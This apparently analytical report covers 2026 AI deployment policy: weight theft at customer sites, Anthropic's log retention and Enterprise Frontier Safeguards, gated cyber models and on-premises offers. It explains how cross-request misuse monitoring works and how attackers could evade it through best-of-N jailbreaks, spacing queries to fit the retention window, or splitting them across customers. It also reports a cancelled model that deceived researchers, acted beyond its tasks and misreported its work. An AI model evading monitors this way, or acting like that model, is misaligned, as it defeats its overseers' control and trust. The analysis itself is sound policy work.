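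For a fixed p, the formula overstates the chance of at least one theft because it treats the sites as independent, when they share hardware and software. A flaw in one server is probably present in all of them. If half of a 1% yearly risk comes from a shared flaw that exposes every site, and the other half from local causes such as bribery, the chance of at least one theft across 100 sites is about 40%, rather than the 63% the formula gives. If the entire risk came from a shared flaw, the chance would be 1%, however many sites there were.

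But p, the risk of theft at each site, is unlikely to stay fixed as the number of sites grows. An attack that works on this type of equipment generally is more valuable when a thief can choose among 100 sites, and more customers have a machine on which to develop such an attack. Thieves also look for the weakest site. If 99 sites each have a 0.1% risk and one careless site has a 20% risk, the chance of at least one theft is 27.5%, compared with 9.5% if all 100 have a 0.1% risk.

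Nobody outside these companies has a good estimate of p, and the companies may not have one either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that no theft of closed weights had been confirmed, but this is weak evidence about a product that only recently reached customers' buildings. Even if 50 sites ran for a year without a known theft, that record would rule out only a yearly risk above about 6% per site, with 95% confidence and assuming the sites were independent. It would also leave out any theft that nobody had noticed.

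Judging each sale only by the risk it adds has the same weakness as judging model releases that way. If each site has a 1% yearly risk of theft, the first site adds one percentage point to the chance that the weights are stolen. The 101st adds only about 0.37 points, because the weights would probably be stolen from one of the first 100 anyway. A developer would have to set a limit on the total risk before the first sale and count every later site against it.

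## Misuse monitoring when the customer keeps the data

Locked hardware may stop customers from copying a model, but it does not stop them from using it to attack others. To catch such misuse, a host has to keep requests for a time so that it can compare many of them. Many organisations that want models on their own premises object to their requests being kept. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of records from business users of its most capable models. Customers resisted, and by November Anthropic had a replacement that let them keep the records themselves.

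### Why a provider may want to keep logs

A filter that checks one request at a time doesn't take earlier requests into account. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. The company's own security staff might ask both questions as part of their normal work, but from anyone else, the two together may be preparation for a break-in.

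Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. A filter that keeps no records cannot connect the variation that succeeds with the hundreds that failed.

A simple calculation shows how much the records can add. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and a certain kind of borderline question is three times as common in attackers' traffic as in other people's. Each such question then triples the odds that the account belongs to an attacker, so after k questions the odds are

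3^k / 9,999.

| Borderline questions on record | Chance that the account belongs to an attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 2.4% |
| 8 | 40% |
| 10 | 86% |

A host could hardly block an account over a 0.03% chance of misuse, but an 86% chance is ample reason to investigate. If the host deletes each request after answering it, it can't combine evidence across requests, so its estimate stays at the figure in the first row. Real detection is harder, because an honest security consultant also asks many such questions, and the tenth adds little evidence to the first nine.

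How long the host keeps records also matters. If it keeps them for 30 days, an attacker who asks one borderline question every four days never has more than eight on file, which keeps the chance at 40%. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for storing data for a meaningful period but never argued that detection requires 30 days specifically.

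### The 30-day rule of June 2026

Anthropic introduced the rule on 9 June with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Until then, eligible organisations could have zero data retention on any Claude model. For these two models, Anthropic required 30-day retention of prompts and answers on every platform, and it planned to do the same for later models of similar ability. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

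Automated systems searched the records. Anthropic's staff could not read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers could open flagged conversations. A tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted unflagged records after 30 days unless the law required it to keep them. It could keep flagged material for up to two years under its general policy, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

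Customers who used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service had to switch on retention, using a setting that InfoQ (2026) calls "provider_data_share". Despite the setting's name, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS stores and processes the records itself, does not share them with model developers, and may have its own staff review flagged content. Anthropic's reviewers may therefore never have seen a Bedrock customer's conversations, even under the June rule.

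### Why customers objected

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned companies that using one of the new models would void a zero-retention agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out. A bank that had promised its clients that no AI developer stored their data would have had to notify them, rewrite contracts and apply its rules for storing sensitive material to Anthropic.

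Many of these firms already monitor their own employees, and Help Net Security reports that they objected to who did the reviewing, not to review itself. Legal or professional rules often limit who may see a client's privileged letters to a lawyer, unpublished financial results or reports of a drug's side effects. An Anthropic employee who opened a flagged conversation might not be allowed to read it.

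TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* links to another TechRadar report that Microsoft had limited employees' use of Fable 5 over the data retention rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models' reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. The security firm Securosis asked whether Anthropic, under pressure from the US Defense Department, could be trusted not to hand data to the government, and criticised AWS for introducing retention without warning.

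In a risk report in mid-August, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October, before selling shares to the public, discusses Fable's retention problems on page 49, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He lists them among the possible reasons why Anthropic's revenue grew by "only" 45% in the third quarter, along with unpopular Claude models and a strong rival from OpenAI. With several possible reasons, it is impossible to tell how much revenue the rule cost Anthropic, but a company whose revenue grows by 45% in three months is not in immediate danger from it.

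### OpenAI's announcement and Anthropic's reply

On 19 August, OpenAI instead promised approved business customers zero data retention on its most capable models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Axios reports that the system looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined signal without the prompts or answers. The data can stay on infrastructure the customer controls, or OpenAI can store it encrypted with the customer's keys.

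The next day Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, posted that Anthropic was building something similar with more than 100 customers. The Stack quotes him as saying the two companies had reached "the same conclusion - and the same solution". Anthropic could not have consulted that many customers overnight, so it must have begun the work before OpenAI's announcement. The announcement may still have affected how soon Anthropic spoke about its work and what it offered in the meantime.

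On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which leaves the records in the customer's own cloud account. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. The public beta opened on 23 November, so for 83 days eligible customers could use the models without the comparison across requests that Anthropic had called essential. The interim arrangement continued after the beta opened, and on Bedrock it runs until 31 December. Anthropic's *Covered Models* also extends it to Fable 5.2, which came under the retention policy only on 9 November.

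Anthropic attached conditions to the exemption. Customers could generally use it only for their own internal applications, filters still applied to individual requests, and Anthropic could withdraw the exemption if it found misuse. These conditions reduced the risk from strangers but did less about stolen passwords, which Anthropic had given as one reason for monitoring.

### How the new system works

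1. An employee or a program sends a prompt to Claude. Filters check the prompt and the answer immediately, as before.
2. The system writes an encrypted record to storage in the customer's own account with Amazon or Google. The record can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). The provider deletes its temporary copy.
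3. The customer holds the encryption keys, decides who has access and keeps the audit logs. It must keep the records for 30 days.
4. Software from Anthropic reads the stored records and looks for patterns. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, described occasional 15-minute scans to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs this software.
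5. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case. This contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the conversations concerned, but no prompts or answers.
6. The customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also receives an alert and other data about the monitoring, but it cannot open the conversations.

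For example, a thief might steal an engineer's access key and use it to look for flaws in another company's network. A Safety Case could point the engineer's employer to 14 conversations held between two and four in the morning. Its security team could learn within minutes that the engineer was asleep at the time, and cancel the key. An outside reviewer would have to ask the company first.

The team may need its own copy of those conversations. Exame reports that the customer's staff cannot directly read the stored records because of their protected format, even though the records are in the customer's account and encrypted with its keys. Investigators would then presumably look up the identification numbers in the company's ordinary logs, if it keeps any.

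Monitoring software can still read customers' records when the customers control the keys. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* noted in August that this software has to decrypt conversations to scan them, so a promise that no employee can see them does not mean that no system can. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its design by then. According to Metz, OpenAI is now testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its model processes them.

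A dishonest customer could perhaps stop the monitor from reading its data by withdrawing the key. But Anthropic or its cloud partner would presumably notice that the scans had failed, and could refuse that customer's requests because the model still runs on the provider's servers.

### What changed from the June rule

| | June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on each request | Yes | Yes |
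| Length of records | At least 30 days | 30 days |
| Place of storage | Anthropic, or the cloud company on some platforms | The customer's own cloud account |
| Encryption keys | The provider's, or the customer's as an option | The customer's |
| Automated search across requests | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of flagged conversations | Approved Anthropic staff, or AWS staff on Bedrock | The customer's staff |
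| What Anthropic can learn | The content of flagged conversations, where it stored them | An alert, monitoring data and the customer's report |

The largest loss is human review by someone outside the customer's organisation. Anthropic accepts that a person reading a flagged conversation helps by confirming real misuse and dismissing false alarms. The customer now has to do this work and pay for it. If the software raised 100 false alarms a month and each took half an hour to review, a security team would spend 50 hours a month on them and might start closing cases without reading them.

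Anthropic also learns less about new kinds of attack. Its reviewers could previously recognise a trick at one company that they had seen at another, but now they see only a category such as offensive cyber activity. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* reports that Anthropic may not use the conversations to train its filters.

Attacks that spread across several companies may become harder to find for the same reason. Help Net Security describes an operation, which Anthropic documented in September, that targeted about 50 organisations and used an AI agent to pass tasks to other agents. Suppose such an attacker holds stolen keys from five customers and asks ten borderline questions, two through each customer. If the software scans each customer's storage separately, it finds only two questions at a time, and the estimated chance of an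 attacker is 0.09% instead of the 86% it would be with all ten. Anthropic could still compare monitoring data across customers, but it would have less to compare without the text.

The system's privacy protections also have gaps. On Anthropic's own platform, they cover requests sent through the main programming interface but do not automatically cover uploaded files, batch job results or sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents.

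### A weaker safeguard or a more acceptable one

The order of events supports the view that competition weakened the safeguard. Anthropic warned that the rule would hurt its business if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did the opposite, and within two weeks Anthropic announced a replacement and gave eligible customers zero retention before the replacement existed. That interim exemption is the clearest concession in the case, because Anthropic gave up the records without gaining another way to monitor across requests. Its formal policy did little to prevent this. Offensive cyber activity is not one of the four threats in Anthropic's safety policy, although it was the main influence on the August risk report, including the decision on retention (rud.is, 2026).

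On the other view, the new system increased monitoring. Before June, customers with zero data retention had no monitoring across requests. Those who use the new system now have 30 days of records and an automated search. OpenAI also moved from plain zero retention towards a system that looks for patterns. If competition simply drove monitoring down, neither company would have had a reason to add it for customers who wanted none.

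If customers reject a model because of a safeguard, that safeguard doesn't prevent misuse of the models they use instead. A law firm that rejected Fable 5 in June could use an older Claude model or a rival's model without retention, or run an open-weight model that nobody outside the firm monitored. Whether the change reduced harm overall depends on how many such customers return and how much misuse customers' own reviewers miss that Anthropic's would have caught. Nobody has published figures for either.

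Both views are partly right. Because of competition and customers' objections, Anthropic lost its access to the conversations and, for a few months, the monitoring too. The loss of monitoring is not permanent, at least for customers who move to the new system when their exemption runs out. Extending the exemption again in January would be much better evidence of steady erosion than anything that happened in 2026.

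The case is also evidence about whether organisations insist on running models on their own hardware. Anthropic says it consulted every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Wells Fargo, one of these banks, said the system "gives us exactly what we asked for", namely logs in an environment it manages, under its own keys. Claude still runs in the cloud, so at least some large banks seem to care more about who holds the records than about where the model runs. However, Anthropic chose which statements to publish, and Help Net Security describes the 100 customers as a self-selected group, so this is weak evidence of what a Turkish bank or a defence ministry would accept.

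### Claude inside the customer's data centre

Nine days after the beta opened, AWS announced on-site Claude for AI Factories, where the automated safety checks run inside the customer's building. HeadTopics reports that retained data also stays there, which implies that an installation can keep records, but it doesn't mention any alerts or other safety reports going to Anthropic.

Anthropic's retention rule would not apply to most on-site Claude models. In late November its list of covered models contained only versions of Mythos and Fable. AI Factories mainly offer Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, for which eligible customers can have zero retention even in the cloud. A bank that moves its Opus work from Bedrock to its own building therefore had no requirement to keep records before the move either.

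Fable, which AI Factories offer in some regions, is different because it is a covered model. Anthropic states that its policies apply wherever a covered model is offered, so the 30-day rule should apply on-site as well. The public beta of EFS covers Anthropic's own platform, the version of that platform on AWS, Bedrock, and Google Cloud. AI Factories are not on that list, but they deliver Claude through Bedrock, and AWS could extend EFS to them.

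Doing so would require little new technology. AWS could store the records on disks in the customer's building, run the scans there and send only the alert to the parent region. A Safety Case is a few lines of text and contains no prompts. The customer would have to let those lines leave the site, and a ministry might object even to a message that someone there had triggered a warning about biological weapons. If the alert stayed inside too, Anthropic would still have the filters on each request but would not learn of patterns across requests.

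### OpenAI's models and air-gapped Gemini

AWS applies a looser rule to OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock than to Fable. It keeps only traffic that a filter has flagged, for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask for zero retention. This saves storage and protects honest users, but it makes patterns harder to find. Neither question in Houze's example looks suspicious alone, so a filter would probably miss both, and AWS would have nothing to compare later. AWS exempts the gpt-oss models altogether, which makes sense because anyone who wanted to avoid monitoring could download them.

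OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing for eligible business and API customers, and the system allows for data stored on infrastructure they control. That would suit an AI Factory, but neither Axios' account of the system nor the reports of the on-site offer mention using the two together. Buyers of OpenAI's models for an AI Factory should therefore not assume that OpenAI would detect a stolen key.

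For Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, the harmful-content detection tools and audit logs serve the customer. The connected version has a link that could carry an alert to Google. An air-gapped installation has no such link, so a Safety Case could leave only if somebody physically took it off the site.

A vendor could require customers by contract to share misuse alerts, for example by collecting them whenever it delivers new software. If a ministry received software every six months, an alert would wait three months on average to be collected. If the ministry also deleted its records after 30 days, about five-sixths of the alerts would refer to conversations already deleted. The vendor could ask the ministry to keep flagged conversations longer, but would have to trust it to hand over all of them.

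### When the organisation itself is responsible

Review by the customer works best when the customer and developer want the same thing. A bank wants to know if a thief has its password or an agent has broken into a database. It has less reason to investigate when its own management ordered the misuse.

Suppose a state-owned energy company uses Claude to break into a foreign competitor's network, and a Safety Case about offensive cyber activity reaches the company's security team. An analyst would have to open the conversations, recognise that the work was not an authorised test of the company's own systems, and save the evidence before it expired. The analyst would then have to report it to someone other than the managers who had approved the attack, and might be fired for it. The person assigned to report back to Anthropic might be one of those managers.

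With the hosted system, Anthropic gets its own alert and can ask the company for an explanation. If the company said it was testing its own network, Anthropic could not read the conversations to check, but repeated alerts would give it grounds to end the service. AWS also reserves the right to suspend customers who break its rules or ignore its questions. It could presumably do the same in an AI Factory, provided it or Anthropic received the alert.

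Inside an air-gapped ministry, the analyst would be the only safeguard after the filters. Reporting misuse to the developer might mean revealing state secrets, which is a serious crime in most countries. Even if the developer believed the analyst, it could not switch the model off. An inspector or a parliamentary committee with access to secret material could review the cases instead, but only if the contract allowed it or a law required it.

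Without such a reviewer, the developer has to rely mainly on choosing its customers well. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its checks on customers vary by sales channel, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. In an on-site sale the buyer deals mainly with AWS, so much of the vetting may fall to AWS, which also earns money from the servers.

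## Restrictions that held, and other causes of the on-premises offers

Anthropic gave up its own 30-day record of business customers' requests after customers objected and OpenAI made a rival offer. Some developers loosened other restrictions in 2026 too, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reserved their models' most dangerous hacking abilities for approved customers, and OpenAI cancelled a model it had planned to sell. These decisions are evidence against the view that competition steadily erodes safeguards.

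### Hacking abilities for approved customers

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical, its highest level of cyber risk. According to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026), OpenAI limited the released version to defensive security work and planned to open the advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, its programme for security professionals.

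*OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* (Shivam, 2026) describes two tiers of Daybreak. Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general-purpose models for tasks such as analysing malicious software. Red gives them models trained for authorised attacks, which security firms use to test their clients' defences. Applicants must verify their identity, secure their accounts and accept monitoring.

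In August, OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out requests such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, completed 95% of them. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% for Blue customers and 1.5% with its ordinary safeguards.

On 5 November, OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find vulnerabilities while staying within the targets a researcher has authorised. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that only a select group of Red customers could use it at first, with the rest to follow over the next few weeks. By default, API requests must come from approved networks. The system also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, 2026). These checks need a connection to OpenAI, so they could not work in an air-gapped installation.

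The Vanguard USA also relays a TechCrunch report that some security researchers object to the limits on Blue because they feel at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. This pressure might eventually make a developer drop such limits, but so far OpenAI has approved more customers and still checks them. In November it opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to everyone in Red and offered early Astra access through Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers.

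On 30 September, Google first released Gemini 4 Argon to a select group of cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) describes their version as free of guardrails. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Free users still had to wait, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

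The restriction lasted only thirteen days, but Google had announced a phased release from the start, as Mint's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon* reported, so there is no sign that rivals forced it to widen access early. The special cyber version remained limited to vetted defenders, though The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* reports that Google planned to admit hundreds more.

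Anthropic sells one model in two forms, Fable with full safeguards and Mythos with fewer. In October it reorganised its programme for vetting security customers into three levels of access. Infobae lists Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and Fable for AWS AI Factories, but not Mythos, so Anthropic does not appear to offer Mythos on customers' premises.

There seems to be no public figure for the sales lost to any of these limits. The loss is probably small, because each developer still sells a version of the same model for ordinary programming and office work, and a security firm that needs more can apply for access. The developer also has a strong reason to keep the limits. If a stranger used Astra to shut down a hospital, OpenAI could expect lawsuits and perhaps a government order like the one that suspended Fable 5. In the terms used earlier, the extra profit π from selling these abilities to everyone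 is small, and the developer's share s of the harm is fairly large.

On-premises deployment is harder to refuse, because banks and ministries have large budgets and the harm from putting a model in their buildings is less certain and harder to trace. A developer could therefore keep its hacking tools restricted for years and still give in to customers who want to run its ordinary models on their own hardware.

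### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November.

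The gap was at most seven weeks, and customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra during it. OpenAI has not said what the gap cost. If GPT-6.1 would have raised sales by 5%, and OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year, as an unconfirmed report had it, seven weeks without the increase would cost roughly 0.05 × 70 × 7/52, or $0.47 billion, which is 0.7% of a year's revenue.

A longer delay would cost disproportionately more if customers started to leave. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A developer that held back every new model for six months might lose much of its business.

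The cancellation is also weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because the model's faults would have annoyed customers. A company that asks an agent to tidy a spreadsheet does not want it to open the payroll system. There were therefore both safety and commercial reasons for a delay, whereas the commercial reasons favour on-premises hosting, because a bank that wants Claude in its own building sees that as an improvement to the product.

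GPT-6.2 Astra was more capable than its predecessor and went on general sale with the same Critical cyber rating. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it was also the first public OpenAI model rated High for its ability to speed up the development of new AI, and that OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters on dangerous requests.

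| Model | First restriction | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Select organisations and approved Daybreak participants | Paying customers can use its successor; OpenAI still reserves its cyber models for approved customers |
| GPT-6 Cyber | A select group in Daybreak Red | OpenAI had promised access to all of Red within weeks |
| Claude Mythos | Fewer safeguards than Fable, for a narrower group | Missing from the models announced for customers' own sites |
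| Gemini 4 Argon | Cyber defenders and other trusted testers | Developers, businesses and paying subscribers can use it; the special cyber version is for vetted defenders |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled it before release | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra |

### A pledge to pause that depends on competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have before it develops or releases more dangerous models. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that version dropped a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

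Suppose Anthropic discovers that its next model could help people make a biological weapon, and that adequate safeguards will take three months to build. The new policy still leaves room for a pause if the nearest competitor is a year behind, but Anthropic can carry on if the competitor is only a month behind. The second case seems much more likely, since Yeni Şafak notes that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long.

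This is probably the best documentary evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, because Anthropic's policy makes its commitments depend on what rivals do. As Yeni Şafak also reports, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. thezvi reads the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whether or not rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

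However, the pledge covered developing models, not who may hold their weights. The looser policy also did not lead to looser conduct in every respect. Less than four months later, Anthropic introduced the retention rule, which it expected customers to dislike. OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra was reported in the same week that Google announced Argon, so at least one developer accepted a delay without a comfortable lead.

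### Changes of policy at Meta and Alibaba

Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then replaced Llama 4 with the closed Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). On 10 August it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also called for lower barriers to open models in the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026).

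Alibaba did something similar. It kept its most capable Qwen models, called Max, closed from late 2025 and openly released only smaller ones, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. On 16 July 2026, its Chinese rival Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The next day, President Xi Jinping urged countries to seize the opportunity of open-source AI. Two days after his speech, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max and said it would publish the weights.

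The Atlantic Council describes this as a return to open weights, although Alibaba has only promised the weights and has not yet released them. The dates do not show whether Alibaba was reacting to Moonshot or to the president. It may have planned the launch long before either acted, since a model with 2.4 trillion parameters takes months to prepare, but it could have decided to release the weights at short notice.

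Before that, Alibaba had sold its best model only through an API for more than half a year, while Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai gave theirs away. Meta closed its main model during the same period. Open-weight competition therefore did not force every company to become more open. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and Alibaba from online shopping, so they can change their policies on openness more easily than Anthropic, which depends on selling access to its models.

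But nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. If companies switched between open and closed releases at random, the best freely available model could still only improve, because earlier open models would remain available. A customer's free alternative to Claude therefore gets better over time even if many developers stop publishing weights. This supports part of the erosion argument but doesn't show how closed developers will respond.

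### The open-weights letter

On 24 July, technology companies signed a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral among the signatories. The companies argue that America's lead in AI will depend on spreading capable models through the economy as well as on building the most powerful ones.

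All six have something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and a company with its own server needs chips even if a cloud provider already has plenty. Nvidia also makes the open-weight Nemotron models. The Atlantic Council reports that Nvidia and the software company Palantir have announced a system for running Nemotron at secure sites for US government agencies. The agencies would own the resulting weights.

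Microsoft rents out servers for open-weight models and could save money by using them. In June it said it was considering running one of its office assistants more cheaply on a version of DeepSeek V4 or another open model. Hugging Face runs a website where people download models, Mistral sells services for the models it gives away, and IBM sells both its Granite models and equipment for companies' own data centres. Meta released Muse Glimmer 17 days after the letter.

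Commercial interest doesn't make the letter wrong. Its sentence "Relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe" is hard to dispute, since hackers can break into closed systems and outsiders cannot inspect them fully. But the sentence doesn't settle whether publishing a particular model would make the world safer or more dangerous, so a closed developer could agree with it and still keep its weights secret.

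The letter could affect closed access indirectly. The US government may be less likely to restrict open weights when such large companies support them, and closed developers would continue to face free competitors. The letter came too late to explain Google's on-site Gemini or AWS's first AI Factories, which both date from 2025.

### Explanations for the on-site offers

According to Infobae and UA.News, TechCrunch linked Claude's arrival in customers' data centres to the growing use of open-weight models. This is a journalist's interpretation, and neither outlet reports a statement from Amazon or Anthropic confirming it.

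| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Turkey's banking regulator publishes its rules on where banks keep their systems |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes the weights of R1 |
| April 2025 | Google announces Gemini for customers' own sites |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases gpt-oss; Google makes air-gapped Gemini generally available |
| 2 December 2025 | AWS launches AI Factories, without Claude |
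| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic files its prospectus |
| 2 December 2026 | AWS offers Claude on AI Factories and presents Nitro v7 at the same conference |

Competition from open-weight models fits best as an explanation for Google's offer, because Google presented the offer as an alternative to open-source models and tools. In Clubic and Infobae, the three Claude customers that Amazon named instead cite data rules, confidentiality and digital sovereignty. None of them mentions an open-weight model or says what it would have used without Claude. However, Amazon chose which customers to present and might not have wanted one that praised a free alternative.

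Closed developers can also respond to open-weight models by cutting prices. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic reduced the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, after a fivefold cut by OpenAI in July. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro still cost half as much as Opus 5.5. Yet on Vercel's service, where open models processed more than half of the text in August, Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending, which left at most about a third for open-weight models. These were hosted customers, but the figures suggest that Anthropic did not have to offer its models in customers' data centres to find enough business.

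Laws on data location can explain who wants the product but not why it appeared in December 2026. Turkey's rules were more than six years old by then. They began to matter to AI developers only when language models became useful enough for banks to want to use them with customers' account data, which happened well before AWS offered Claude.

Government procurement is also only a partial explanation. AWS aimed AI Factories at public agencies from the start, according to ExecutiveBiz's *AWS Launches On-Premise AI Factories for Enterprise, Government Customers*, and Google already had permission to run its air-gapped system for secret US government work. Government demand was probably a major reason for both systems. It is a weaker explanation for adding Claude to AI Factories, because of the three customers Amazon named, only Petrobras has any state ownership, and it was still studying the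 idea.

Rivalry among cloud companies is a better explanation for AI Factories themselves. O'Donnell wrote in December 2025 that a year earlier AWS had signalled no interest in putting its AI systems in customers' data centres, and that "Market reality intervened" after other large suppliers began offering this. A bank with an AWS installation in its building is also likely to buy more from AWS. RCR Wireless' *AWS AI Factories could dash Telco's sovereign AI dreams* (2025) points to this lock-in and notes that telephone companies, which already own data centres and power supplies, had failed to compete.

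For AWS, then, a popular model is partly a way to sell machines and other services. Anthropic has its own reasons to cooperate. It relies on Amazon and Google for computing power, and both own shares in it and resell its models. According to NDTV Profit, the prospectus warns that cloud providers could favour their own models over Anthropic's in price, placement or access to computing power. Anthropic might also worry that if it refused to supply AI Factories, AWS would promote another model there. OpenAI's models were an obvious candidate, and ENTER.CO's *Claude en centros de datos* reports that AWS is bringing them to AI Factories too.

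Better security hardware explains the delay in offering Claude on-site more convincingly than fear of rivals alone. Google had sold air-gapped Gemini for 15 months before AWS offered on-site Claude, and AI Factories had existed for a year without it. If fear of rivals had been enough, Claude should have arrived sooner. UA.News reports that Amazon named Nitro v7 as one of the reasons Anthropic agreed, and AWS presented Nitro v7 and on-site Claude at the same conference.

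Amazon makes Nitro v7 and so has an interest in crediting it. Secure hardware also only makes an offer possible, since a developer still needs customers who want it. Still, a company responding only to competition would have had less reason to wait for a new generation of chips. Most plausibly, data rules and confidentiality created the demand, competition with other cloud companies led AWS to build for it, and Nitro v7 removed one of Anthropic's objections. Open-weight models probably made AWS and Anthropic more interested in these customers, but there is less direct evidence for this so far.

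This account could be wrong if Anthropic had already decided to go on-site and was waiting for the annual conference to announce it. Anthropic's refusal to put Claude on similar systems that lacked Nitro v7 or equivalent protection would support the account. If Anthropic offered Claude on-site through a less secure system soon after losing a large customer to an open-weight model, that would be strong evidence for TechCrunch's reading.

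Anthropic's plan to list its shares may have made new customers more attractive. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, five weeks before the offer. Quarterly growth had just slowed from 145% to 45%, and the company had committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers. But the listing is unlikely to have started the project, because five weeks is very little time to negotiate and build such a product. OpenAI's models also came to AI Factories at the same time as Anthropic's, even though Bloomberg reports that OpenAI had postponed its own listing until 2027.
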